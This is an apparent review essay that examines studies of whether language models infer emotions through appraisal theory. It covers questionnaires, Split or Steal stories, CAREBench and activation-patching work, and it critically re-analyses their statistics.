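All three models predicted that a person would be more cheerful after a good outcome than after a bad one. GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 also lowered their ratings of control as the stories got worse. But GPT-4 rated control about the same for losses and aversive situations, whereas text-davinci-003 gave them different ratings. Text-davinci-003 always rated changeability zero, while ChatGPT lowered its changeability rating only for losses and GPT-4 only for aversive situations. All the models rated control lower than people did.

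The results for blame were also mixed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reproduced the human pattern of self-blame, which started higher in the aversive stories than in the loss stories and declined as the aversive stories went on. By the second part, people blamed others more in the aversive stories than in the loss stories, but no model reproduced this difference.

The models' answers about coping were further from people's. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the highest possible rating to the importance of staying calm and composed in every story, so this rating did not change with the story's details. Yongsatianchot and colleagues suspect that the uniformly high ratings came from the training that teaches chatbots to give answers people approve of.

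The wording of the prompt affected the answers considerably. The researchers tried eight arrangements, which varied where the instructions appeared, whether the model answered in words or numbers, and whether it received the questions one at a time or together. When GPT-4 received the questions together, its rating of control in the aversive stories rose between the first two parts instead of falling. In one arrangement GPT-4 rated the aversive situations as more controllable than the losses throughout, but its control and changeability ratings did not both follow the human pattern in any arrangement.

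The models did have some concept of control. When the researchers told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer as a person with depression, both rated control and changeability lower and self-blame higher, as psychologists would predict. They could adjust their ratings of control when the prompt described the kind of person making them, but they mostly failed to work out control from the events.

People may have had an advantage here, because they have dealt with critical colleagues and know what tends to help, which the stories do not explain. A friend's departure also differs from a colleague's criticism in many ways besides control, so the questionnaire compares two types of event rather than two versions of one event. A model could treat both events as equally controllable and still respond correctly if only the control changed.

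### Broken promises

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, came closer to changing one appraisal at a time. They started from Split or Steal, the television game that Houlihan and colleagues had used to study human observers. In their version, John and Bill promise each other, before choosing, that they will split $10,000. They also put the same dilemma in two other settings. In one, the heads of two rival firms agree to cooperate on a venture worth $10 million. In the other, Kelvin and Brenda agree to commit to their relationship, and each can then commit or disappear.

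The description of the outcome may come with up to two further sentences about what John thinks:

- There are four possible outcomes, depending on which of the two men split and which stole.
- John thinks the outcome is fair, or thinks it is unfair, or the story does not mention fairness.
- John thinks that he was mainly responsible, that Bill was, or that both were, or the story does not mention responsibility.

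These combine into 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 versions. With three settings and three wordings of each, there are 432 forward items. For each item, a model chose which of six emotions John would most likely feel: anger, disappointment, happiness, pride, regret or relief. It then rated each emotion on a three-point scale, such as "not angry", "slightly angry" and "very angry".

Four models took the test, and guessing among the six emotions would score 17%:

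| Model | Agreement with the theory label |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 57.9% |
| o3-mini | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% |

Three of these are small models that anyone can download, and o3-mini is a compact OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Gemma beat o3-mini by only about ten items out of 432, a gap so small that it hardly needs explaining, though Yeo and Jaidka suggest it arose because o3-mini specialises in mathematics and science.

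For most emotions, there was a statistically significant interaction between fairness and the outcome. Anger was generally highest when John had split and Bill had stolen. But when the story stated that John thought the outcome was unfair, some models, particularly Gemma, rated his anger as high whatever had happened. Who was responsible made little difference. Yeo and Jaidka had expected John to be angriest when he had split, Bill had stolen and John held Bill responsible, but the ratings did not support this.

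The backward test had 150 items, 30 in each of five settings. The model was given John's emotion and had to infer the outcome and his appraisals. When John was angry, disappointed or regretful, the models usually answered that he had split and Bill had stolen. They rarely answered that both had stolen, although John would also get nothing in that case.

All four models linked emotions to goal congruence. o3-mini's goal congruence ratings for joy and anger differed by 2.0 points, the most a three-point scale allows. The models' results were again weakest for accountability. Llama's ratings of who was responsible did not differ significantly between emotions, and the other models' ratings did, but not in a reliable pattern. The question about John's own responsibility, as printed, offers "mainly", "slightly" and "very" responsible but no option for "not responsible", which may have made the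 results less clear.

### What the theory key rewards

The percentages depend on a theory label, and Gandhi and colleagues had found that such labels often differ from the majority answer. Here the key assigns emotions to outcomes as follows:

| John | Bill | Emotions in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | Joy, relief, regret |
| Splits | Steals | Anger, disappointment, regret |
| Steals | Splits | Joy, pride |
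| Steals | Steals | Disappointment |

Most outcomes have more than one emotion, and the paper does not specify whether choosing any one of them counts as correct. If it does, guessing would score (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) / (4 × 6) = 37.5% rather than 17%, and the models' chance-corrected scores would be between .23 and .33 rather than between .42 and .49.

The table also leaves out fairness and accountability, the two appraisals that the stories vary. Suppose both men split, and the story adds that John thinks this was unfair. The table still lists joy, relief and regret as the correct answers. A model that used the added detail and answered "disappointment", as appraisal theory would suggest, would be marked wrong, even though the experiment was meant to detect this kind of change. If the researchers scored the answers by this table alone, the percentages are weak evidence of whether the models used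 the appraisals, and the ratings are better evidence.

The answer key is also doubtful in places. It includes no regret when both men steal, and guilt is not among the six options, although Houlihan and colleagues found that observers expect players who steal to feel both emotions.

### Is this fast, associative thinking?

Psychologists distinguish System 1 thinking, which is quick, automatic and based on associations, from System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Yeo and Jaidka conclude from their results that the models mostly behave like System 1, because they link unfairness with anger instead of weighing all the details of the situation.

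The link between unfairness and anger is weak evidence for this, because appraisal theory predicts it and Yeo and Ong's meta-analysis supports it. A careful reader reasoning from the theory would also expect John to be angrier when he thinks he was treated unfairly.

The two explanations make different predictions when the unfairness favours John. If he steals, Bill splits, and John thinks the result is unfair, he has gained $10,000 at Bill's expense, so guilt would be a more natural response than anger. A model that rates John as very angry here has probably reacted to the word "unfair". Gemma's consistently high anger ratings suggest this, and they are the best support for Yeo and Jaidka's interpretation. However, Yeo and Jaidka say only that certain models show this pattern, and the interaction between fairness and outcome means the answers did not depend on fairness alone.

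The models' anger ratings barely changed with accountability, and this result is harder to interpret. The models had understood the sentences about accountability, because their ratings of responsibility rose and fell with what the story stated. But when John keeps his promise and Bill breaks his, any reader can already see who is to blame, so a further sentence blaming Bill adds little. The three-point scale may also have hidden a difference, because if John is already "very angry", his rating can't rise when he also blames Bill.

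A fairer test of accountability would use an event that leaves it unclear who is to blame, such as Ruth's missed ferry, with a finer scale and human observers for comparison. Yeo and Jaidka had no human answers to their 432 items, so people might have neglected the accountability sentences too. Researchers can also replace the appraisals given to a model and see whether its answer changes.

The backward results do not establish System 1 thinking either. Yeo and Jaidka say the models were confused because they linked both anger and disappointment to being betrayed, but their own answer key does too. The question also asked for a single outcome. Suppose John is disappointed 90% of the time when Bill alone steals and 70% of the time when both steal, and the two outcomes are equally common. When John is disappointed, the best single guess is always that Bill alone stole, even though John has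 often stolen too, so a careful observer would also rarely choose the other outcome.

o3-mini reasons at length before answering, yet it scored no better than Gemma 7B. If the other models fell short because they lacked slow reasoning, o3-mini should have had an advantage. Either its extra reasoning did not include the appraisals, or the answer key gave no credit for it. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that some small models give too much weight to unfairness and too little to blame, but it cannot establish whether language models in general reason about emotions by association.

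### Telling neighbouring emotions apart

Changing an appraisal often changes the answer from one unpleasant emotion to another, so a model has to distinguish similar emotions. Hota, Zhang and Jokinen (2026) tested this in *Emotionally Aligned?* with 11 stories, each written to fit the appraisal pattern of a particular emotion. Seven stories were about happiness, joy, pride, boredom, fear, sadness and shame. The other four were about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, which are all unpleasant but differ in appraisals such as urgency and the power to address the problem.

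An earlier study collected answers from 106 people. The models received the same stories and instructions, ten times each, and either rated the intensity of every emotion in the set or chose one. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o took only the second half of the test.

| | Seven emotions, intensity | Seven emotions, choice | Four unpleasant emotions, intensity | Four unpleasant emotions, choice |
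|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | .68 | .70 | .20 | .01 |
| Gemma 3 | .67 | .00 | .18 | .00 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | .60 | .28 | .37 | .19 |
| Phi-4 | .66 | .43 | .32 | .55 |
| GPT-4.5 | – | – | .53 | .07 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | .61 | .00 |

Hota and colleagues conclude that the models cope with basic emotions but struggle with subtler ones. For the intensity ratings, this is less clear than it looks. While R² fell, the typical error fell as well, from .08 or .09 on a scale from 0 to 1 to .02 or .03. Both can happen at once if people's own ratings varied less. We can estimate the variation from the two figures:

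standard deviation of people's ratings ≈ error / √(1 − R²)

For DeepSeek-R1, this gives .08 / √.32 = .14 for the seven emotions and .03 / √.80 = .03 for the four unpleasant ones. The other models' figures give similar results. People's average ratings of anxiety, despair, irritation and rage were therefore almost the same throughout, so the models had hardly any differences to predict.

The forced choices are better evidence of a problem. People's answers were fairly concentrated, so they could evidently tell these emotions apart when they had to choose one. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o often agreed with them about anxiety and despair but frequently chose wrongly for irritation and rage. With only four stories, two such mistakes are enough to make a score very low. The small number of stories probably also explains how Phi-4, a much smaller model, scored .55 while GPT-4o scored .00.

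Hota and colleagues propose giving language models an explicit model of appraisal to correct these errors. That might help, but their experiment did not test it. The experiment also used a different plot for every story about a given emotion. A pair of stories that differed only in the person's power to act would test more directly whether a model uses that difference to tell irritation from rage.

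More recent work suggests that models' answers generally change in the direction the theory predicts. In 2026 Thejll-Madsen, Yongsatianchot and Marsella, who had asked GPT-4 about Robert's team three years earlier, published *A systematic evaluation framework on emotion inference for large language models using appraisal theory*. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised 2026) cites it as evidence that models reproduce the relations between appraisals and emotions that the theory predicts.

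In *Too Categorical to be Human*, people and eight models imagined themselves in everyday situations, each paired with a named emotion, and rated their appraisals. The models' ratings differed more from one emotion to another than people's did. Such a model could shift its answers in the right direction with every change to Ruth's story and still make sadness, anger and guilt more distinct than they are for the people on the quay.

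## Do models get the appraisals right, and do they use them to reach the emotion?

A model that reads about the taxi driver's errand may rate the driver's accountability at 5 out of 5 and answer that Ruth is angry. Both answers fit appraisal theory, but one need not have led to the other. The model might infer the anger from the blame, as the theory describes. Or it might have learned two separate facts, that people blame drivers who run errands and that people who miss ferries this way get angry:

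- event → appraisal → emotion
- event → appraisal, and separately event → emotion

Measuring accuracy doesn't show which of these routes a model takes, because either can produce the right rating and the right emotion. To find out, researchers have to change the appraisals the model works with and see whether its emotion answer changes too. They began with the easier task of measuring how good the ratings are.

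### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

*Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) tested models on 241 posts from a Reddit support forum about COVID-19. Two linguistics students rated how each writer saw the situation on 24 appraisal dimensions, from 1 to 9, and gave a written reason for every rating. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) differed from the students' ratings by 1.69 points on average, about as much as the students differed from each other on posts they both rated (1.73). But it tracked the differences between posts less well, with a correlation of .39 between its ratings and the students', compared with .50 between the two students. Five open models did much worse, with average errors between 2.4 and 3.9 points.

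Crowd workers judged ChatGPT's reasons slightly more factual and more useful than the students', but Zhan and colleagues had them judge its reasons only when its rating was within a point of a student's. So the comparison measures how well ChatGPT explained a good rating, not how often its reasoning was sound. The people who wrote the posts had not rated anything, so nobody could check the students' ratings against theirs.

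The crowd-enVENT corpus includes the writers' own appraisal ratings. Ruder and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its 1,200 masked texts on all 21 appraisals. GPT-4's typical error (RMSE) against the writers' ratings was 1.45 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.57 for a single human reader. GPT-4 came closer than the average reader on every appraisal, though only slightly (1.61 against 1.63) on whether someone else had been in control. Its ratings were also consistent, with an average correlation of .87 between five runs on a sample of 108 texts.

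An error of 1.45 is still large, since someone who answered 3 to everything might have done about as well. GPT-4 was more accurate than the typical reader, but part of that advantage could come from giving moderate, typical ratings where individual readers gave more extreme ones.

### Does voting help?

Ruder and colleagues also combined five answers to each text by majority vote. They report that this cut GPT-4's error from 1.61 to 1.12 and the human readers' error from 1.57 to 0.99.

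These gains are too large to take at face value. Voting removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next, and GPT-4's answers varied little, with a typical difference of 0.61 between two runs. Half the square of that difference, about 0.19, is the variance peculiar to each run, and averaging five runs removes four fifths of it:

√(1.61² − 0.8 × 0.19) = 1.56

A majority vote is not quite an average, but it should not do much better than an average. The human figure of 0.99 is also doubtful, since Troiano and colleagues got 1.46 from the majority ratings of the same readers. The two papers probably calculated the error differently. If so, five answers from GPT-4 are only slightly better than one, because the model tends to make the same mistake each time.

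Longer prompts seemed to do harm. GPT-4's error on single answers was 1.45 with the plain prompt and averaged 1.61 after the researchers added a question about its confidence. Asking it to name the emotion as well raised the majority-vote error from 1.12 to 1.22. Nearly all of that second increase came from three of the 21 appraisals:

| Error in GPT-4's majority ratings | Without the emotion question | With the emotion question |
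|---|---|---|
| Writer's own responsibility | 1.03 | 2.26 |
| Other people's responsibility | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| Responsibility of circumstances | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Average of the other 18 appraisals | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Answering 3 every time could not produce an error as large as 2.26. The prompt asked for a bare list of numbers in a fixed order, with the three responsibility items next to each other. A mix-up in the order is at least as likely an explanation as Ruder and colleagues' suggestion that a wrongly guessed emotion confused the model.

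Longer stories, however, helped both GPT-4 and human readers. When the researchers grouped the texts by length, the correlation between length and error was −.79 for GPT-4 and −.75 for readers. These are correlations between averages, so length predicts the error on any one story much less well. But their similarity suggests that GPT-4 and the readers often failed because a text of a line or two lacked the information they needed.

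### A bias towards powerlessness

Some errors are systematic. An appraisal bias is a stable tendency to evaluate events in a skewed way. For example, a person who habitually underestimates their own power will see a missed ferry, a bad review and a leaking roof as beyond their control, and will feel helpless more often than other people. In *Aware Yet Biased*, Tak, Gratch and Scherer (2025) looked for such biases in GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0.

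*Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (Tak, 2025) describes two studies. In the first, models predicted writers' emotions and appraisals from 5,636 accounts of emotional experiences by English, French and German speakers. They were accurate overall, especially on joy and anger, but consistently had trouble with shame, fear and irritation. They did equally well when the instructions were in English and the account was in another language. Their predictions for appraisals of control and power were close to random.

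The second study used a corpus designed to show how people differ in their appraisals. Both models appraised events much as an agreeable, emotionally competent person would who feels powerless, is dissatisfied with life and has little faith in their own abilities. This agrees with the earlier questionnaire study by Yongsatianchot and colleagues, in which every model rated control lower than people did.

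The two results show different failures. If a model rates everyone's control two points too low, a researcher can correct it by adding two points. Near-random ratings can't be corrected this way because they don't get the order right. Tak found that adding personality information to the prompt reduced the bias somewhat, but inconsistently, and that GPT-4 and Gemini responded differently to the same information.

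Tak worries that a chatbot with this outlook could reinforce helplessness in vulnerable users. The concern is reasonable, but these studies measured ratings, not their effect on anyone. It is also unclear whether human readers would have judged the writers' control any better, and answering that would require a dataset that includes observers' judgments.

### *CAREBench*

Sun and colleagues collected 1,000 accounts of recent events from people in Britain and the United States. Each experiencer then worked through the steps of appraisal theory in order:

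- They answered five open questions, about how much the event mattered, whether it went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control and who or what was most responsible.
- They rated 22 statements from 1 to 5. These divide the five topics into finer parts, so that "control" includes whether the person could leave the situation and whether someone else could handle it.
- They rated how positive and how negative they had felt, and chose as many as they liked from ten groups of positive emotion words and ten groups of negative ones.

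For 500 of the stories, five observers each went through the same steps without seeing the experiencer's answers, which gave 2,500 sets of ratings. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same for the experiencer's side of every story. Of the other four, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are small general-purpose models that anyone can download, PsyLLM is a small model further trained on artificial counselling dialogues, and EmoLLaMA is an older one trained on emotion analysis. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning because they had found no significant benefit from it in a pilot.

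The next table compares everyone with the experiencers. Appraisal error is RMSE divided by the range of the scale. Lower appraisal error and higher F1 are better.

| | Appraisal error | Negative emotions, example F1 | Positive emotions, example F1 | Positive emotions, micro F1 | Positive emotions, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average observer | .389 | .564 | .615 | .525 | .470 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .357 | .639 | .490 | .535 | .499 |
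| GPT-5.2 | .365 | .630 | .556 | .517 | .475 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .430 | .617 | .513 | .509 | .466 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .395 | .601 | .450 | .463 | .403 |
| PsyLLM | .349 | .593 | .441 | .451 | .394 |
| EmoLLaMA | .443 | .532 | .224 | .383 | .322 |

Claude and GPT-5.2 rated appraisals more accurately than the average observer, and PsyLLM was more accurate than both. As with GPT-4, though, always choosing the middle of the scale might have done about as well. The comparison also favored the models, as usual, because quirks in individual observers' ratings lower their scores.

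The ratings of control give context for Tak's result. Claude's error on whether the experiencer controlled the situation was .353 and GPT-5.2's was .352, compared with .409 for the observers. Errors were lower on whether the situation was good, at .275 for Claude, .262 for GPT-5.2 and .315 for the observers. Control is hard for both people and models to infer from a story, and these two newer models were no worse at it than the observers. The results for accountability were more mixed. Both models did better than the observers on whether the experiencer was responsible, but GPT-5.2 did worse than they did on whether someone else was (.451 against .402), which is the appraisal that should separate anger from sadness.

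### The missing positive emotions

On negative emotions, all the models except EmoLLaMA did better than the average observer. On positive emotions, all six did worse by example F1, which Sun and colleagues call a general weakness. But Claude, which is .125 behind the observers on example F1, is slightly ahead of them on micro F1 and macro F1, and GPT-5.2 is about level with them on both.

Stories without any positive emotion may account for the difference. Only 456 of the 1,000 experiencers reported a positive feeling. In one story, a friend has to have a much-loved dog put to sleep. Suppose the experiencer and an observer both chose no positive emotions, but a model chose "sympathy". If a correct "none" counts as a perfect answer, the observer gets 1 for that story and the model gets 0. Micro F1 pools all the answers, so the model's mistake is one false alarm among thousands.

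Claude's answers fit this explanation. It identified 59% of the cases in which experiencers reported sympathy, compared with 28% for observers, but only about a fifth of its "sympathy" answers were right. Sun and colleagues likewise attribute the low scores to an imbalance between precision and recall. The models seem to have less trouble recognising positive emotions than predicting when people would say they felt none.

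Whichever average is used, both models did worse than observers on some emotions. Observers scored .59 on hope, while Claude scored .46 and GPT-5.2 scored .41, mainly because the models often missed it. Both also did worse on disgust and on the group of words that includes inspiration and admiration.

Sun and colleagues compare this pattern to child development. Children learn early to judge whether an event is good or bad for someone, and only later to judge who controlled it and who was responsible, so the models may lack the later skills. Guilt and shame fit this explanation poorly. Both depend on holding oneself responsible, yet Claude and GPT-5.2 scored higher than observers on guilt (.39 against .25) and shame (about .41 against .32).

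All these emotion scores should also be read with caution, since the stories often name an emotion. They do so because the interview that produced each story asked how the situation had left the person feeling. For example, a father whose flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled after boarding writes that he was angry and heartbroken. A model can get "angry" right without inferring anything from the cancellation, so the task is partly a test of emotion recognition.

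### Comparing the written reasons

The models also answered the five open questions as if they were the experiencer. Two evaluators compared the answers for 100 stories with what the experiencer had written. They judged 57% of both Claude's and GPT-5.2's answers consistent with the original, compared with 45% of the human observers'. When they had to pick the single best match, they chose the human observer's answer 15.2% of the time, Claude's 14.9% and GPT-5.2's 12.1%.

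Sun and colleagues conclude that models are worse than people at appraisal reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Claude and the human observer differ by 0.3 percentage points on the best match, and the two evaluators agreed on the best match only 22% of the time. The automatic scores also slightly favour the observers, but those scores count shared words and phrases, which is a weak test of whether the reasoning is right.

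The individual answers are more informative. In one story, a friend's 96-year-old mother had died, and the experiencer said the event had neither helped nor hurt. The human observer answered that it had hurt. Claude correctly answered that it had not, apart from some frustration at being unable to visit. In another, a basketball fan had watched a favourite team lose. The fan wrote that they had no control because they were only watching from home, and the observer wrote much the same. Claude agreed but added that losing the bet on the game had made them feel "completely powerless and frustrated". Claude's more dramatic answer doesn't affect the rating of control, which is low either way, but it could affect a judgement about emotion.

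### Adding the reasons to the story

To see whether models use appraisals, Sun and colleagues gave them the story again with the experiencer's written reasoning, the experiencer's 22 ratings, or the model's own written reasoning. The table shows how scores changed compared with the story alone. A negative change is an improvement for appraisal error but a decline for F1.

| | Appraisal error, with experiencer's reasoning | Appraisal error, with model's reasoning | Negative F1, with experiencer's reasoning | Negative F1, with experiencer's ratings | Negative F1, with model's reasoning |
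|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −.019 | +.017 | −.009 | +.029 | −.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | −.022 | +.011 | −.003 | −.013 | −.103 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −.036 | +.020 | −.010 | +.008 | −.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.052 | −.033 | +.005 | +.007 | −.073 |
| PsyLLM | −.002 | +.022 | −.029 | −.006 | −.039 |
| EmoLLaMA | −.009 | +.001 | +.009 | +.018 | −.017 |

Adding the experiencer's reasoning made every model's appraisal ratings more accurate. In the four open models, the researchers added this reasoning one topic at a time. Reasoning about accountability, control or certainty mostly improved the ratings on that same topic. Reasoning about relevance and goal congruence helped less, presumably because the models could already infer these from the story.

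Better appraisals did not reliably produce better emotion answers. Example F1 for negative emotions hardly changed, even when models had all 22 of the experiencer's ratings. Micro and macro F1 rose for most models with the added reasoning because the models found more of the experiencer's emotions, but they also named more that the experiencer had not felt. The ratings helped more with intensity. For example, Claude's error in judging how positive the experiencer felt fell by .047.

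Even the improvements are hard to attribute to appraisals alone, because the experiencers' reasoning contains facts that are not in the story. The father adds that it would have been the family's first trip to Disneyland, and the answer about the dog includes its age, 14. A model may do better with this text simply because it has more information about what happened.

All six models got worse at naming negative emotions when they reread their own reasoning, which contains no new facts. GPT-5.2 fell from .630 to about .527, below the average observer. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in their reasoning, as Claude did about the basketball game. When a model rereads that reasoning, it apparently uses its own exaggeration as evidence of what the experiencer felt.

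Chain-of-thought did improve results for Gandhi and colleagues, but their questions stated most of the relevant facts and left only a short deduction. In the *CAREBench* stories, the model has to guess what a real person was thinking, and writing out that guess does not make it more accurate.

### Swapping one person's reasoning for another's

The third experiment comes closest to testing whether models use appraisals to reach the emotion. Sun and colleagues looked for cases where the experiencer and an observer had rated the same appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave the model the story with the experiencer's reasoning, then the same story with the observer's, and recorded how its answers changed.

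Ruth might write that she was responsible because she had turned down an earlier ferry, and rate her own accountability at 5. An observer who has not heard about that ferry writes that the taxi driver was responsible, and rates Ruth's accountability at 1. The difference between their ratings is −4. If the model's rating falls from 5 to 2 when it reads the observer's text instead of Ruth's, its change is −3. The researchers correlated the human differences with the model's changes across many stories, and did the same for emotions.

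The appraisal ratings of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen followed the swapped text on most of the 22 items, with moderate to strong correlations. Llama's and PsyLLM's ratings followed it more weakly, and EmoLLaMA's hardly followed it at all. In every model but EmoLLaMA, judgements of how positive or negative the person felt changed strongly with the text. They changed most when goal congruence changed, as appraisal theory predicts. The models' choice of emotion words changed mainly with goal congruence and with how much the event mattered. In all the models, answers about positive emotions changed less than answers about negative ones.

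Llama and PsyLLM named negative emotions more accurately than the average observer (.601 and .593, against .564), yet they were much less sensitive to the swaps than Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen. EmoLLaMA came close to the observers, at .532, while barely responding to the reasoning. A model can therefore do well on emotion labels without depending much on the appraisals it is given, since the stories often name a feeling that it can use instead.

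The correlations for the more sensitive models are consistent with several possibilities. One is that their ratings change in the right direction but not by enough. If people's ratings differ by −4, −2, +2 and +4 in four stories, and a model's ratings change by −2, −1, +1 and +2, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the model's changes are only half as large. Getting only the direction right is nearly enough, since changes of −1, −1, +1 and +1 would give a correlation of .95. Such high correlations are more likely here because the cases were chosen from opposite sides of the midpoint, so people's ratings always differ by at least two points in one direction or the other.

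Alternatively, the model may infer the emotion from the tone of the reasoning, without using an appraisal. For example, an observer of the cancelled flight explained why it mattered by calling it "a massive disappointment". Replacing a calm answer with that one changes both the appraisal and the emotional language, so the correlation cannot separate their effects.

Finally, the experiment shows how a model responds when the text states an appraisal. Claude may respond correctly to a sentence in which Ruth blames herself, yet fail to infer her self-blame from the story alone. Sun and colleagues accept that sensitivity to the text does not prove causal reasoning. To settle this, researchers need to examine the model's internal activations, or at least change an appraisal without changing the wording around it.

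### Prompting for appraisals first

If models do not reliably use appraisals on their own, a prompt or further training might make them do so. Most attempts so far have used conversations, where the speaker's words already express some of the emotion.

In *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction*, Wang, Teotia and colleagues (2026) had models infer what a speaker expected, decide whether the other person's words violated that expectation, and then predict how the speaker's emotion would shift. Across eight models and four collections of conversations, information about the expectation raised accuracy by at most 2.4%. Information about the violation alone often lowered it. This makes sense, because words that violate an expectation can be either better or worse than what the speaker expected. The models predicted the direction of emotional shifts better than chance, but they predicted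 no change too often.

*Third-Person Appraisal Agent* (Hong, Sun and Chen, 2025) reports a larger gain from combining a prompt with training. The prompt asks the model to identify the key elements of the situation and decide whether they support or contradict the speaker's goals and expectations. During training, when the model gives the wrong emotion, it has to propose a different one that would better fit the speaker's intentions, and it can try again up to five times. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, then adjusts the model using the record of these attempts.

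The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 1,000 remarks from IEMOCAP, a set of two-person conversations, and tested it on 700 others with six emotions to choose from:

| Mistral 7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the cause of the emotion | 45.7% |
| Plain prompt | 48.1% |
| Appraisal prompt, no training | 51.0% |
| Ordinary training on the correct emotions | 51.5% |
| Appraisal training without the appraisal prompt | 49.9% |
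| Appraisal prompt and training | 54.6% |

The full method beats the plain prompt by 6.5 percentage points and ordinary training, a fairer baseline, by 3.1 points, or 22 remarks out of 700. The prompt appears to matter more than the details of the reinforcement learning. Leaving out the appraisal instructions led to 33 more errors, while removing either of the two rewards added only two or three.

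Hong and colleagues' training depends on human labels because the model keeps revising until its answer matches the emotion in the dataset, though they describe the training as free of human annotation. They credit the imagined alternatives with raising the number of correct answers by nearly 30% after three rounds, but elimination could achieve that without any reasoning about the speaker. With six emotions and the first answer ruled out, a model that guessed among the other five without repeats would correct three fifths of its mistakes in three tries.

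The trained model also did better on material from outside IEMOCAP. On essays about distressing news, its accuracy at rating the writer's empathy rose from 68% to 72%, and at rating distress from 69% to 75%. The scoring was lenient. An answer within two points on a seven-point scale counted as correct, so always answering 4 would be right for every rating from 2 to 6. Human judges also preferred the trained model's explanations of everyday conversations to the original Mistral's. On understanding the speaker's motives, they chose the trained model's explanations in 72% of comparisons and the original's in 6%.

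A model that gives a better explanation did not necessarily use it to reach its answer. Hong and colleagues describe a model that writes its appraisal and then names the emotion, but the response format in their prompt puts the emotion before the explanation. A language model writes text in order, so in a reply that follows this format, the written appraisal cannot have influenced the choice of emotion.

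## What happens inside a model between the event and the emotion word?

A model's written explanation may be unrelated to how it reached its answer, but anyone with a copy of the model can read the numbers it computes as it works out an answer, or change them partway through and see how that affects the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) did both with ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for a language model. The researchers looked for appraisals only in the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B.

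### Reading and changing activations

Suppose we give this model the text "The taxi driver stopped to run an errand, and Ruth missed the ferry", followed by "Answer:". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers. The lists then pass through 16 layers. In each layer, attention units copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the colon's list can include information about the driver and the errand. A feed-forward unit then processes each token's list separately. The numbers at any stage are called activations. After the last layer, the activations at the colon determine the next word, which might be "anger".

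A linear probe predicts a quantity, such as how much Ruth blames someone else, from a weighted sum of activations:

reading = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activations. Researchers find the weights (the v's) and the constant b by fitting the formula to many stories with known ratings. If the colon had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 2, the reading would be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, whether or not the model uses it. The activations may also encode the sentence's length, which has no bearing on how Ruth feels.

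Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on a second story, in which a storm cancels the ferry, and the model answers "sadness". They copy some activations from that run into the same place in the taxi run and let the model finish. If it now answers "sadness", the copied activations carry information that helps determine the answer. In a knockout, a related method, researchers replace activations with zeros or random numbers and check whether the answer gets worse.

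Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations. The probe's weights define one such direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's reading. In the example with two activations, a step of length 1 raises the reading from 4 to about 5.1. Arithmetic guarantees this increase, so the experiment tests whether the emotion word changes too.

### Where the emotion appears

Tak and colleagues used stories from crowd-enVENT and restricted the models' answers to its 13 labels. Each model chose the writer's label at least about 40% of the time. For each model, the researchers then kept only the stories it had labeled correctly, which left at least 2,700.

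In Llama 3.2 1B, linear probes at the colon predicted the emotion more and more accurately up to about layer 10, and hardly improved after that. The other nine models showed the same pattern, levelling off around their middle layers. A slightly more complex probe did considerably better in the early layers, so some of the information is there before a linear probe can find it.

Patching identified the same part of the model. Copying all activations at the colon had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 it usually transferred the other story's emotion. Copying only the attention output worked best in layers 9 to 11, and copying only the feed-forward output worked best slightly later. Knocking out attention also did the most damage in those layers and made little difference in later ones. Attention in the middle layers therefore seems to bring the emotional information to the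 colon, where the feed-forward units process it. When the researchers asked for the first word of the sentence instead of the emotion, the last layers mattered most, so the result is not just an effect of the prompt's format.

Keeping only the correct answers made the results harder to interpret, because in every remaining story the writer's emotion and the model's answer are the same word. A probe that predicts "anger" may therefore be detecting the writer's emotion or only the word the model is about to output.

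At layer 9, the colon begins to draw heavily on emotionally important words, but the stories contain emotion words, and a model that only detected words such as "furious" would do the same. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested for this with 96 stories that convey an emotion without naming it, such as one about a table set for two with an urn across from the untouched plate. Each had a neutral counterpart. In six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes separated the emotional stories from the neutral ones perfectly. Probes that had to identify which of eight emotions a story conveyed scored lower than on stories with emotion words, by under 2% in the larger models and about 5% to 7% in the smallest.

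The models were therefore not relying only on emotion words. But when Keeman copied activations from stories with emotion words into stories without them, the model got better at naming the emotion of the story it was given, whichever emotion the copied activations came from. The specific emotion did not carry over, but a signal that something emotional had happened apparently did. The earlier patching may therefore have succeeded partly because both stories contained emotion words.

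### Concepts before emotions

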